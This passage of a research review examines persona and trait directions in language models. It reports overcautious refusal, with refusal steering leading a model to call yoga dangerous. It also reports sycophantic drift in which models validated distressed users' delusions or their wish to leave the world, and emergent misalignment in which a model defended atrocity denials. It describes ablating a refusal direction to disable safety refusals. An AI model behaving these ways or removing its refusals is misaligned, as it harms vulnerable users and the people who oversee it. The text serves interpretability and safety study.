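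In one example, Qwen agreed to play an information broker who deals in insider tips. With the cap, it stayed in the role but refused the user's requests or suggested legal alternatives. This is some evidence that the assistant end of the axis involves harmlessness as well as a reluctance to pretend.

The cap works less well as a general measure of good behavior because position on the axis also depends on language. Yoo and colleagues extracted a separate axis for each of 31 languages. The cosine with the English axis ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili. Two separate extractions in Swahili agreed at 0.886, so noise doesn't explain the low figure, although unchecked machine translation could have contributed. In all 30 other languages, Qwen's default state lay below the cap calibrated on English, so an ordinary answer in Swahili looks on the English axis as if Qwen were partly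 in character.

### Drift in long conversations

A model can also move along the axis without being told to play a role. Lu and colleagues had three other language models act as users, in conversations of up to 15 turns about coding, writing, emotional problems, or the nature of AI. The tested models stayed mostly near the assistant end in conversations about coding or writing, although Gemma drifted somewhat in writing. They moved steadily away from that end when the user was emotionally vulnerable or pressed them about their own awareness.

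Most of a model's drift along this axis seems to be a response to the user's latest message rather than a gradual slide. The content of that message explained 53% to 77% of the variance in the model's next position, but only 10% of the variance in how far it had moved since its previous reply. A few practical questions could bring a model back toward the assistant.

In some of the drifting conversations, Qwen assured a user with a worried family that the user was not losing touch with reality, and Llama endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind. When Lu and colleagues replayed these conversations with the cap, the models hedged or encouraged the user to seek out other people. The original failures are closer to sycophancy than to malice, so the cap reduced two different faults. That is consistent with a single axis, but these are a few selected conversations. Developers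 also train the default assistant to avoid both faults, so anything that restores it should reduce both, even if they have separate causes.

Danilov and colleagues saw something similar at the level of features. When users expressed strong emotions, Immersive Simulation Mode sometimes became active and the assistant turned theatrical, even though nobody had asked it to play a character. Gemma entered this state immediately, while Llama entered it gradually over several turns.

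### How far distance predicts harm

Lu and colleagues also measured how well distance from the assistant predicts harm. In the first turn, each model took on one of the 275 roles and answered a harmless question, which gave its position on the axis. In the second turn, it received a harmful request. The team combined the roles with 10 opening questions and paired each of the 2,750 resulting openings with 440 harmful requests.

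The correlation between distance from the assistant and the rate of harmful answers was 0.39 to 0.52, so distance explains about 15% to 27% of the variation in that rate (the squared correlation). Because each rate is an average over 440 requests, distance would predict a single answer less well.

Models near the assistant end very rarely gave harmful answers. Farther away, how often models gave harmful answers depended on the character. The demon gave more of them than the angel, although the two are about equally far from the assistant. Distance from the assistant seems to make harmful answers possible without determining whether a model gives them.

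This pattern would produce a correlation even if the axis had no moral content at all. Let d be a character's distance from the assistant and w its wickedness, both between 0 and 1, with every combination equally likely. Suppose that wickedness shows only to the extent that the model has left the assistant behind:

harm = d × w

Distance and wickedness are unrelated here, yet distance and harm have a correlation of √(3/7), or about 0.65. Lu and colleagues found lower correlations than that, so a moderate correlation is no reason to think that the axis itself runs from good to bad.

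### Emergent misalignment and the assistant's place among characters

If narrow fine-tuning only moved the assistant toward the far end of this axis, the result would be role miscasting, in which the model plays a bad character in place of the assistant but its other characters stay the same. The alternative is persona corruption, in which every character becomes worse. Miscasting should move the default assistant relative to the other role vectors, while corruption should shift all of them.

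In preliminary experiments on several model families, researchers extracted vectors for 48 to 200 roles before and after narrow fine-tuning. All the roles moved in roughly the same direction, which is consistent with corruption, but they also moved together in a control model that stayed aligned, so narrow fine-tuning may simply cause a common shift. Within each family, the models gave the most misaligned answers when the assistant had moved away from its end of the axis more than the other roles had. This favors miscasting, although each family had only three to five fine-tuned models, and only the Qwen family had enough for a meaningful significance test.

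Two further results from these experiments support different conclusions. The average misalignment of the played roles did not significantly track that of the default assistant, although we would expect it to if fine-tuning corrupted every character. However, steering against the common shift reduced misalignment in the Qwen models, and worked better than steering against the assistant's own extra movement, though this steering against the common shift failed in Llama.

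Costa and Vicente provide evidence against pure miscasting, the idea that training merely recasts the assistant as a toxic character. When the original models played toxic characters, they gave care and fairness low ratings on a questionnaire about moral values. Most of the models trained on insecure code still rated both highly when answering as themselves. If pure miscasting were correct, their answers should have been more like the toxic characters' answers.

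The drop in the effective number of directions among characters in Qwen3 235B also suggests more than a common shift. Costa and Vicente measured that number with the participation ratio:

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λₙ²)

Two equal variances give a ratio of 2, while variances of 9 and 1 give 100/82, or about 1.2. Moving every character by the same amount doesn't change the ratio, because the differences between them stay the same. At the final layer, insecure-code training lowered the ratio by 10.5%, about 7 percentage points more than secure-code training did. Averaged over all 94 layers, the gap was only half a percentage point. In the preliminary experiments, the ratio instead rose after every fine-tune, including the controls. It is therefore unclear whether misalignment training makes a model's characters more alike.

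Emergent misalignment also seems to change a model's beliefs more than ordinary role-play does. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) trained a classifier to read from a model's activations whether a statement is true, and scaled its output so that false statements average 0 and true ones 1. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B to play Darwin and 14 other historical figures. Scores for falsehoods these characters would have believed rose by only 0.05. In an emergently misaligned copy of the same model, scores for falsehoods denying or excusing historical atrocities rose by 0.28. When challenged, the misaligned copy maintained a planted claim 56% of the time, compared with 14.2% for the historical characters.

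The two experiments used different statements, so the numbers are not strictly comparable. The depth of the change may also depend more on the training method than on whether the character is bad. When Sturgeon and colleagues used a more thorough form of character training, the shift toward true rose to 0.124, and the characters defended their claims 62.3% of the time. But a model's manner and stated identity can clearly move away from the assistant's while its representation of the facts barely changes, and emergent misalignment changes more than manner and stated identity.

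### Distance from the assistant as a measure of badness

Distance from the assistant can't be used to measure badness. Harmless characters such as a bard, an angel and perhaps even the ordinary assistant answering in Swahili would count as bad. The measure could also miss harmful models near the assistant end of the axis, because that end reflects a helpful professional's manner as well as their conduct. A model trained on subtly wrong medical advice may still write like a consultant, and a model can cheat on coding tests without adopting any character.

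The measure is more useful as a warning that a normally well-behaved model has left its usual role, since its behavior then depends on which character it has adopted. This fits with OpenAI's success in using an assistant persona latent to repair misaligned models. A direction for badness would have to separate one character from another, as the reckless-versus-cautious contrast in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* does. About 82% of that subspace lay outside a comparable one for writing style, so it captures more than a change of manner. That is harder to claim for the assistant axis, which has roles such as reviewer at one end and bard at the other.

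## How far the directions for malice, sycophancy and deception overlap

If malice, sycophancy and deception all lay on one line from good to bad, their trait vectors would point in roughly the same direction. Researchers have extracted many trait vectors, mostly to steer models, and some have measured how closely the vectors align.

### From a description to a trait vector

In 2025, Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced the usual method for finding a trait's direction, under the name "persona vectors". Researchers describe a trait in a few sentences, then turn the description into instructions to show the trait and instructions to avoid it. The model answers the same questions under both kinds of instruction. An LLM judge scores the answers, and the researchers discard any that are incoherent or fail to follow the instruction. The trait vector is the mean-difference direction between the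 two remaining sets. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026), for example, combined 20 questions with five phrasings of each instruction.

Trait vectors can overlap just because of how the traits are described. *Steering at the Source* (2026) includes "using deception and cruelty as tools" in its definition of "evil", so a vector for evil should overlap somewhat with one for deception even if the model represents cruelty and lying separately. The paper also defines hallucination as making up facts to appear more knowledgeable, which is close to deception. Its definition of sycophancy covers praise and telling users what they want to hear but doesn't mention harm, so an overlap between evil and sycophancy would be better evidence of a shared axis than an overlap between evil and deception.

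Researchers also read the activations at different points in the text. Moskvoretskii and colleagues average over the model's answer, while other teams use the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything. A vector taken from the prompt may represent the instruction to deceive more than the act of deceiving, so cosines from the two methods aren't strictly comparable.

### Near-synonyms and distinct vices

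Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison in *ORBIT*, which presents a method for steering a model toward several traits at once. They extracted vectors for 13 traits, including evil, deception, sycophancy, empathy and humor, using five positive and five negative prompts for each. Most pairs had small cosines, and the few large ones were between traits with related meanings. Deception and dishonesty had a cosine of 0.76, and honesty and dishonesty had one of about −0.52.

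These two figures are useful for comparison. The cosine between the honesty and dishonesty vectors is only about −0.5, although we might expect a value near −1 for opposites. Each vector presumably picks up something from its own prompts, and Ghasemi and colleagues averaged the cosines over all layers, including some that may hardly represent the trait. The vectors for two different vices would therefore be unlikely to have a cosine near 1, even if the vices had a lot in common.

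Small cosines are also compatible with a weak common component. Suppose five vices each have a cosine of 0.4 with a general badness direction and share nothing else. Any two of them then have a cosine of 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. But if we find the principal components of the five unit vectors without subtracting their average, the first has an eigenvalue of 1 + 4 × 0.16 = 1.64 and the other four have 0.84 each, so the first accounts for 33% of the total. ORBIT's result is good evidence that the vices do not point in nearly the same direction. Whether they share a weak component depends on whether the small cosines between them are consistently positive.

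A large cosine need not reflect a shared moral quality. *PERSONA* (2026), which adds and subtracts personality vectors, reports a cosine of 0.751 between calm and dependable, about the same as for deception and dishonesty, although a calm person need not be dependable. Outgoing and careless have a cosine of 0.635. The paper attributes such values to stereotypes in the training text. The directions for two faults could likewise be similar because the model associates both with an excitable manner. Lu and colleagues found a similar contrast among traits, between calm and flippant. Tones of voice also overlap. Ghasemi and colleagues found a cosine of 0.46 between casual and empathetic in Llama 3.2 3B.

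Sycophancy may be closer to sociability than to malice. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2025), in *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits*, compared a sycophancy vector with vectors for the six traits of HEXACO, a standard model of human personality. It correlated most with extraversion and hardly at all with conscientiousness, emotionality or openness. It also correlated notably with honesty-humility, which they attribute to modesty making a model more sycophantic. If so, the sycophancy vector points partly toward a virtue, the opposite of what we would expect from a single moral axis. In humans, it is people low in honesty-humility who flatter to get what they want. These results are preliminary and come from models with at most 3 billion parameters.

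Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, extracted vectors for evil, hallucinating and sycophantic behavior in Llama 3.1 8B and compared each with 131,072 crosscoder features. A crosscoder is a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns one dictionary of features for two models. No single feature closely matched any of the vectors. The highest cosine was 0.38 for sycophancy, 0.35 for evil and 0.26 for hallucination. The features closest to the evil vector concerned torture and sadism, manipulation, and prompts for getting around safety measures.

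One feature, for dramatic and philosophical prose with introspective monologues, was among the ten closest to both the evil and the hallucinating vectors. Its contribution to their agreement must be small, however. For unit vectors a and b and a unit feature direction f,

a·b = (a·f)(b·f) + the part of the agreement outside f

The feature's cosine with the evil vector is 0.267, and its cosine with the hallucinating vector can't exceed 0.26, so it adds less than 0.07 to the cosine between the two vectors. The feature also represents style, so a model told to be evil and a model told to invent facts may both write theatrically, which would make their vectors slightly similar even if the models shared no intent to harm.

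### Two kinds of sycophancy

These comparisons assume that each vice has one direction, which is not always true of sycophancy. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, separated two kinds. In factual sycophancy, a model corrects a user's false claim and then accepts it when the user pushes back. In opinion sycophancy, the model first stays neutral on a matter of opinion and then adopts the user's view. For each kind, they collected 500 replies in which the model gave in and 500 in which it did not, balanced the replies' lengths, and computed a mean-difference direction.

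The directions for factual and opinion sycophancy had a cosine of +0.84 in Gemma 3 12B and −0.11 in Llama 3.1 8B. Classifiers trained on one kind of sycophancy and tested on the other also did better in Gemma. A classifier trained on factual sycophancy ranked a reply with opinion sycophancy above a non-sycophantic one 91% of the time in Gemma and 61% of the time in Llama, compared with 50% for guessing.

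Steering produced the same contrast. In Gemma, each vector worked about as well on the other kind of sycophancy as on its own. In Llama, the opinion vector changed the rate of opinion sycophancy by 59 percentage points over the range of strengths tested, while the factual vector changed it by only 19. Baez and colleagues also tried to minimize sycophancy in Llama with one combined vector and with two separate ones. The combined vector reduced opinion sycophancy to 14% without spoiling too many answers, and the separate vectors reduced it to 7%.

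Llama may therefore have no single cosine between malice and sycophancy, since the value could depend on whether the sycophancy examples involve facts or opinions. The difference between factual and opinion sycophancy may be somewhat smaller than it looks, because the factual vector had a weak effect in Llama even on factual sycophancy, and Baez and colleagues acknowledge that subtle differences between their datasets probably remain. But other evidence also suggests that sycophancy has several parts. In earlier work, Vennemeyer and colleagues found that they could steer sycophantic agreement and sycophantic praise independently.

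### What else changes when one behavior is steered

The cosine between two vectors may be a poor guide to how their effects on behavior are related. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured these effects directly in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*. They built steering vectors for 67 behaviors, ranging from empathy and thoroughness to writing tests for code and refusing risky requests, using about 50 pairs of prompts for each. They then steered Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B toward one behavior at a time and had an LLM judge score all 67. In each model, between 47 and 52 vectors reliably changed the behavior they were built for, and the main analysis covers the side effects of only those vectors.

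The team wrote six sets of prompts to give each behavior a chance to appear without asking for it: ambiguous requests, coding, questions about a document, emotional support, creative writing and borderline-harmful requests. They screened candidate sets in a trial run, where steering toward a behavior had to change that behavior's score, and by at least 1.5 times as much as it changed any other score. The 1.5 threshold rejects prompts on which all the scores change together, so if it biases the results, it should make a common factor harder to find.

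For each prompt, they steered at five strengths and fitted a line through the judge's scores. If M is the average slope for behavior B when steering toward behavior A, and w is the width of the range of usable strengths, the side effect of A on B is

Δ = w × M

For example, if B's score rises by 10 points per unit of strength and the usable strengths run from −0.02 to 0.02, then Δ = 0.04 × 10 = 0.4 points. These values form a matrix with a row for each steered behavior and a column for each measured one.

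Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a significant side effect, typically 0.20 to 0.25 points, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. Random directions changed the scores by about 0.007. In all three models, a single component explained about 64% of the variance in the matrix. This component contrasts elaborate answers with terse ones, although a share that large might suggest a general factor. Initiative, examples and step-by-step teaching are at one end, and minimal answers and punchy wording are at the other.

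The 67 behaviors do not include malice, sycophancy or deception. The nearest are resisting a user's false premise and admitting uncertainty, so the matrix does not show whether steering toward malice also produces flattery. It does show that one component can dominate the effects of steering without having any moral content. In unsteered answers, the largest component of the same 67 scores explained only 8.6% to 10% of the variance, so two faults that increase together under steering may be almost unrelated in normal use.

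Cosines were also poor predictors of side effects. The best version of the measure explained 23% of the variation on behaviors held out from the fit. One reason is that cosines are symmetric and side effects often aren't. In Gemma 3 4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Of the pairs with significant effects both ways, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. The scores deserve some caution. A second LLM judge agreed closely with the first, but when one of the researchers rated 15 behaviors without seeing the judge's scores, the ratings met the team's standard for agreement with the judge on only four.

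### Reducing sycophancy with unrelated vectors

Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, provide the clearest example of two vectors that have similar effects but point in different directions. They compared Lu and colleagues' published role vectors for a skeptic, a devil's advocate and a judge with a targeted vector, the mean-difference direction from about 2,000 pairs of sycophantic and honest answers. The role vectors were made without any examples of sycophancy.

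The test had 300 questions on philosophy. In each, the user states an opinion and the model chooses between two answers, one of which matches that opinion. The main measure is

s = log p(answer that agrees with the user) − log p(other answer)

Before steering, Gemma 2 27B had an average s of 1.01 and agreed with the user 59.7% of the time. Qwen 3 32B had an average s of 3.00 and agreed 84% of the time. The table shows the change in s and, in brackets, the change in the agreement rate in percentage points.

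| Vector | Gemma 2 27B | Qwen 3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted sycophancy vector | −0.88 (−8.9) | −1.97 (−20.9) |
| Skeptic | −0.71 (−9.6) | −1.82 (−18.1) |
| Devil's advocate | −0.52 (−8.7) | −2.27 (−16.6) |
| Judge | −0.56 (−9.3) | −1.70 (−4.4) |
| Ten random vectors, at the roles' strength | −0.15 (+3.0) | −0.76 (−1.6) |
| Ten random vectors, at the targeted vector's strength | −0.22 (−0.5) | −1.10 (−5.3) |

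On average, the three roles lower s by 0.60 in Gemma, which is 68% of the targeted vector's effect, and by 1.93 in Qwen, which is 98%.

The effects of random vectors make Qwen's 98% hard to interpret. Adding a random vector to Qwen lowered s by 0.76 at the strength used for the roles and by 1.10 at the strength used for the targeted vector. Subtracting these amounts leaves an effect of 1.17 for the roles and 0.87 for the targeted vector, which raises the ratio from 98% to 134%. The same subtraction leaves Gemma's ratio at 68%, so the Qwen figure is much less stable. The random vectors' effects also varied widely in Qwen, and the three roles' effects were only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations beyond the random average, compared with 2.5 to 3.8 in Gemma.

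The agreement rates give a clearer result. Random vectors barely changed Qwen's rate, but the skeptic and devil's advocate vectors lowered it by 17 to 18 points, so their effect is probably real. The judge vector's drop of 4.4 points is less convincing.

Even so, every role vector had a cosine below 0.17 in size with the targeted vector, and in Qwen the cosines were about 0.11 or less. To see how this is possible, suppose that a small push v changes sycophancy by roughly g·v, where g lists how strongly sycophancy responds to each dimension. Let g = (−1, −1), and compare the pushes a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1):

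g·a = −1 and g·b = −1, but cos(a, b) = 0

Two perpendicular steering vectors can reduce sycophancy equally, because in a space with thousands of dimensions, many vectors can have the same effect on one behavior. So when steering toward skepticism has the same effect as steering away from sycophancy, we can't conclude that the model represents skepticism and sycophancy along one direction.

A low cosine does not prove that the mechanisms are separate. In the same example, both pushes work by changing the sum of the two dimensions, which a later layer might use to determine whether the model agrees. So vectors that differ where they are added to the model could still have overlapping effects in later layers. Kelkar and colleagues make the same distinction, and add that even a small component along the targeted vector could have a large effect later in the model.

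In Gemma, though, that component probably doesn't explain the reduction. The targeted vector points toward sycophancy, and its cosines with the three role vectors are zero or slightly positive. If effects are proportional to the size of the push, the part of a role vector along the targeted vector would, if anything, make the model slightly more sycophantic. In Qwen the cosines are negative, but the shared part would lower s by at most about 0.11 × 1.97 = 0.22, while the roles lower it by 1.93 on average. Most of the reduction must come from elsewhere in the role vectors, unless the response is far from proportional.

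A high cosine can be just as misleading. In Gemma, the judge vector has a cosine of 0.65 with the peacekeeper vector, higher than with the skeptic or devil's advocate vectors. Yet the judge lowered s by 0.56 and the peacekeeper by only 0.05.

Roles such as peacekeeper, pacifist and collaborator did not reliably make either model more sycophantic. Qwen may have already agreed too often for an increase to show, but Gemma's sycophancy had room to rise. An increase would have been unsurprising, because Shah and colleagues, whose work Kelkar and colleagues build on, had found that a persona's agreeableness correlates with its sycophancy at up to 0.87. Steering toward the scientist and the contrarian, which are more critical roles, reduced sycophancy in Gemma, but in Qwen steering away from them reduced it. These results don't seem to fit a single axis from flatterers to critics, and they fit a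 moral axis even less, since a devil's advocate is not a better person than a peacekeeper.

With the skeptic and judge vectors applied, Qwen still gave the correct fact in response to all eight true and eight false claims, so the vectors did not simply make it contradict everything. The test was small, and Kelkar and colleagues did not measure malice or deception, so we don't know whether these vectors would reduce other faults.

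### How trait vectors form during pretraining

To see whether trait vectors appear together as a model learns, Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted vectors for evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous behavior from 17 stages in the pretraining of OLMo 3 7B, an open model. A pretrained model does not reliably follow instructions, so they described a character called Alex and had the model continue a story about what Alex would do, for example after finding a neighbor's lost wallet.

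Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, but the traits developed at different rates. Steering toward evil reached its full effect after about 12 billion tokens, while humor had barely emerged by the end. If the model first learned a general distinction between good and bad and later divided it into traits, we might expect the bad traits to develop together. However, the method works only once a model can write coherent text that shows the trait, so the order partly reflects which traits are easiest to write.

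Moskvoretskii and colleagues also drew a map in which similar vectors lie close together. During training, the vectors for evil and impolite moved in parallel, while the one for sycophantic stayed near where it started. They suggest that the model's representations of evil and impoliteness may be intertwined. This fits the finding by Domingues and colleagues that hostility and abuse are closely tied to general misalignment, and sycophancy less so. But a two-dimensional map of high-dimensional vectors can distort distances, and four traits are too few to establish clusters.

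The traits grouped differently when the model was trained as an assistant. Learning from example conversations weakened the effect of steering toward impoliteness, but not toward evil or sycophancy. The effect of steering toward those two weakened in the next stage, when the model learned from comparisons between better and worse answers. They probably weakened together because the training data discouraged both, rather than because their directions overlap.

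The earliest vectors also had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with their final versions, but could still steer the finished assistant. So even two vectors for the same trait in the same model can have similar effects despite a low cosine similarity.

### Whether the vices form one cluster

The table sets the overlaps between faults beside those between harmless traits and roles.

| Pair | Model | Cosine | Source |
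|---|---|---|---|
| Deception and dishonesty | Llama or Qwen, 3B to 8B | 0.76 | Ghasemi and colleagues |
| Honesty and dishonesty | Llama or Qwen, 3B to 8B | −0.52 | Ghasemi and colleagues |
| Most other pairs among 13 traits | Llama or Qwen, 3B to 8B | Small | Ghasemi and colleagues |
| Factual and opinion sycophancy | Gemma 3 12B | 0.84 | Baez and colleagues |
| Factual and opinion sycophancy | Llama 3.1 8B | −0.11 | Baez and colleagues |
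| Evil and a feature for dramatic prose | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.27 | Jiralerspong and Bricken |
| Sycophancy and critical roles | Gemma 2 27B | 0 to 0.17 | Kelkar and colleagues |
| Sycophancy and critical roles | Qwen 3 32B | About −0.11 to 0 | Kelkar and colleagues |
| Skeptic and devil's advocate | Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B | 0.64, 0.71 | Kelkar and colleagues |
| Casual and empathetic | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.46 | Ghasemi and colleagues |
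| Outgoing and careless | — | 0.64 | *PERSONA* |

Malice, sycophancy and hallucination do not seem to form one tight cluster. Malice appears to group with cruelty and rudeness, and sycophancy with sociability, though sycophancy does not always have a single direction. Hallucination is harder to place, and its clearest link to malice, a theatrical style, is weak. The three may still share a weak direction, which might affect behavior more than its size suggests, as the "provocative" latent did in an OpenAI model when it produced both malice and undue validation. But most of what distinguishes a malicious answer from a harmless one inside these models is probably different from what distinguishes a flattering answer from a frank one.

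## Whether refusal and harmfulness lie on the same axis

If one good-versus-bad axis governed a model's dispositions, a model that stopped refusing harmful requests should also become more malicious, and a misaligned model should refuse less. To test this, researchers have to separate three things a model may represent: that a request is harmful, that the model is about to refuse, and that the model is behaving badly.

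Suppose a user asks for a message threatening to reveal someone's secret unless that person pays. An ordinary assistant represents the request as harmful, refuses, and does nothing wrong. If researchers ablate whatever produces the refusal, the model may write the message while still representing the request as harmful. If the user disguises the request well enough, the model may write the message without representing the request as harmful. A malicious model could refuse and then threaten to expose the user for having asked, and a test that only counts refusals would still give it a perfect score.

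### One refusal direction, then several

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) compared activations on harmful and harmless instructions in 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. They computed the difference between the two mean activations at many layers and token positions, then kept the direction that best controlled refusal while changing other behavior least. Ablating this direction in Llama 3 8B cut the refusal rate on harmful requests from 95% to 1%. Adding it to Gemma 7B made the model decline to list the benefits of yoga and describe yoga as potentially dangerous.

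The harmful instructions were also the ones that the models refused, so the direction might represent harm or danger instead of refusal, as Arditi and colleagues acknowledge. They found that the direction separates harmful from harmless prompts even in base models, which don't refuse. This would make sense if pre-training creates a representation of harm and safety training then connects it to refusal.

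Later studies found more than one refusal direction. Wollschläger and colleagues showed in 2025 that refusal occupies several dimensions, as Zhong and Li recount in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026). *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) separates two kinds of refusal in Gemma 2 9B, one for harmful requests and one for requests about the model itself. Their directions had cosines of 0.68 and 0.24, respectively, with a direction built by Arditi and colleagues' method. Ablating the features aligned with either direction selectively reduced that kind of refusal. A model's refusal to talk about itself has little to do with avoiding harm, so refusal is at least partly unrelated to morality.

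### Judging harm and declining to help

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated harmfulness from refusal by reading activations at two different tokens. Chat templates usually add a few formatting tokens after the user's last word. When the team removed those tokens, models refused far fewer harmful instructions, which suggests that refusal forms at those tokens.

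They then compared harmful and harmless instructions, including harmful ones that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. Activations at the last token of the instruction clustered by whether the instruction was harmful, while those at the last token of the template clustered by whether the model went on to refuse. The harmfulness direction comes from the instruction's last token and the refusal direction from the template's.

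Steering along either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction made models refuse harmless instructions, so refusals alone could not show that the directions differ. Zhao and colleagues therefore added a question to each instruction, such as whether the prompt could cause harm, and had the model answer "Certainly" or "No". For harmless instructions, steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction mostly left it at "No".

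This is good evidence that the harmfulness direction is not just another refusal direction, because pushing the model toward refusal should have made "No" more likely. It is weaker evidence that the refusal direction leaves the model's judgment unchanged, because "No" is itself a refusal word. When a reader raised a similar point, the team replied that the refusal direction may work shallowly, by eliciting refusal words.

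*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) partly replicated the result. Steering along a harm direction reversed 33% of judgments in Qwen2.5 14B. In Llama 3.1 8B, it reversed 23% at first, but none in a repeat that used the same steering strength for the harm direction as for a random direction.

Harmfulness may not be a single direction either. Zhao and colleagues found that the harmfulness direction varied between categories of risk, while the refusal direction was more consistent. A model could represent fraud and violence quite differently and still refuse both in the same way. This shared refusal would make its scores on tests of harmful requests rise and fall together, even without a shared representation of badness.

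### The two directions by layer and token

*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how the angle between the refusal and harmfulness directions changes across layers in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. It used 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts, and the same two token positions before the answer as Zhao and colleagues. In Llama, the directions were most similar around layer 12 of 32 and nearly perpendicular in the late layers. In Qwen, their cosine was only 0.05 to 0.17 in most layers.

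They also extracted directions from the first 32 tokens of the answer. If B, H and R are the average activations for benign answers, harmful answers and refusals, then

harmfulness direction = H − B

refusal direction = R − H

The table gives the cosines at a middle layer and a late one.

| Directions compared | Llama, layer 12 | Llama, layer 27 | Qwen, layer 12 | Qwen, layer 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
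| Harmfulness and refusal, during the answer | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Harmfulness before and during the answer | — | — | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| Refusal before and during the answer | — | — | 0.10 | 0.30 |

On a good-versus-bad axis, harmful answers would be at one end, and benign answers and refusals would be together at the other. The direction from benign to harmful answers would then be nearly opposite to the direction from harmful answers to refusals, giving a cosine close to −1. The cosines in the top row are positive instead, which means that refusals lie even farther from benign answers than harmful answers do. Subject matter may explain part of this, since both the harmful answers and the refusals responded to harmful requests. Refusals may lie farthest out because only they mention the harm. In any case, these directions don't simply represent how well the model is behaving.

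Chua and colleagues repeated the analysis in Mistral 7B, Phi-3 14B and Gemma 2 9B, bringing the total to five model families. In all five, they report that harmfulness and refusal separated during the answer, and that each direction resembled its counterpart from before the answer. Before the answer, the separation was clearest in Llama and Gemma and weakest in Mistral and Qwen. The weak separation in Qwen is hard to reconcile with the low cosines they report for it elsewhere.

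The replication is also partly built into the method, because they chose the layer to examine in each model by a score that rewards this very pattern:

score = (1 − |cos₁|) × (1 − |cos₂|) × |cos₃| × |cos₄|

cos₁ and cos₂ compare the harmfulness direction with the refusal direction, before and during the answer respectively. cos₃ and cos₄ compare each direction before the answer with the same direction during it. The result shows that at least one layer in every model family comes close to the pattern, but not that most layers do.

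Token position alone may also explain some of the difference between the two directions taken before the answer, since they come from the same prompts at different tokens. In Qwen, even the two harmfulness directions have a cosine of at most 0.31 at the layers in the table.

Reblitz-Richardson avoided this problem by comparing refusal with moral judgment at a single token. His moral-judgment direction separates activations that come before an approving verdict from those that come before a disapproving one. Its cosine with the refusal direction was 0.10 in OLMo 3 7B, 0.32 in Qwen2.5 7B and 0.08 in Llama 3.1 8B. But activations at that token vary along only about 9 to 15 effective dimensions, so the cosine between unrelated directions can reach 0.4 or 0.5 by chance. None of the three results is therefore evidence of a link between refusal and moral judgment, though this comparison could easily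 miss a weak link.

The ablation results were clearer, and they differed between models. In OLMo, removing the refusal direction ended refusals but barely affected the moral judgment score, which went from 0.75 to 0.73. In Llama, removing it lowered the accuracy of moral judgments from 0.75 to 0.60, while removing random directions had almost no effect. Refusal and moral judgment were therefore causally linked in Llama, even though it had the lowest cosine.

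Reblitz-Richardson also swapped activations between matched requests, but only within a 16-dimensional subspace for moral content. In OLMo, this reproduced 66% of the full swap's effect on moral judgment but only 24% of its effect on refusal. In Llama, the figures were 79% and 85%. The contrast in OLMo is only suggestive, because it comes from 42 pairs of requests and a related measure of the difference was not statistically significant.

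A model's knowledge of right and wrong may still have something like a common axis. In earlier work that Reblitz-Richardson summarizes, directions for different moral foundations (basic concerns such as care and fairness) had average cosines of 0.23 to 0.27 with one another. Their first principal component explained 38% of the variance, compared with 18% for random directions. But a model could know that cruelty and cheating are both wrong without being disposed to avoid them.

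### How refusal relates to misalignment

No study seems to have published the cosine between a refusal or harmfulness direction and an emergent misalignment direction. The closest evidence comes from separate comparisons of refusal and misalignment with the Assistant Axis.

Zhong and Li found that refusal is almost perpendicular to that axis, with cosines of −0.12 in Llama 3.1 8B and −0.06 in Qwen2.5 7B. This fits Lu and colleagues' finding that steering toward the assistant mostly produced harmless answers rather than refusals. By contrast, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports an average overlap of 0.565 between its misalignment subspace and the assistant direction in Qwen2.5 14B.

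It is tempting to conclude that refusal and misalignment are unrelated, but the two figures hardly constrain the angle between them. Even if both came from one model and described single directions, the cosine between refusal and misalignment could be anywhere in the range

(−0.06 × 0.565) ± √(1 − 0.06²) × √(1 − 0.565²) ≈ −0.03 ± 0.82

which runs from about −0.86 to +0.79.

However, refusal does depend on persona. Zhong and Li extracted a direction for a compliant persona, whose cosine with the refusal direction was only −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen. Steering Llama along the persona direction lowered its refusal rate on 313 harmful prompts from 97.4% to 1.6%, although more than half of the answers were degenerate. Ablating the persona direction two layers later brought the refusal rate back to 85.9%, while ablating a random direction had no effect. Their headline figure of 96.8% is less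 informative because it comes from ablating the direction at the layer where they added it, which largely undoes the steering.

A compliant persona isn't necessarily malicious, though, and these tests used only harmful requests. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to separating the effect of a harmful request from that of harmful behavior. In a model fine-tuned to have an evil persona, successful prompts that matched the persona moved activations far along the trait vector for evil, while direct malicious instructions that failed barely moved them. So a harmful request isn't enough to activate the evil direction. The comparison doesn't include direct malicious requests that succeeded, so it can't show whether compliance alone activates it.

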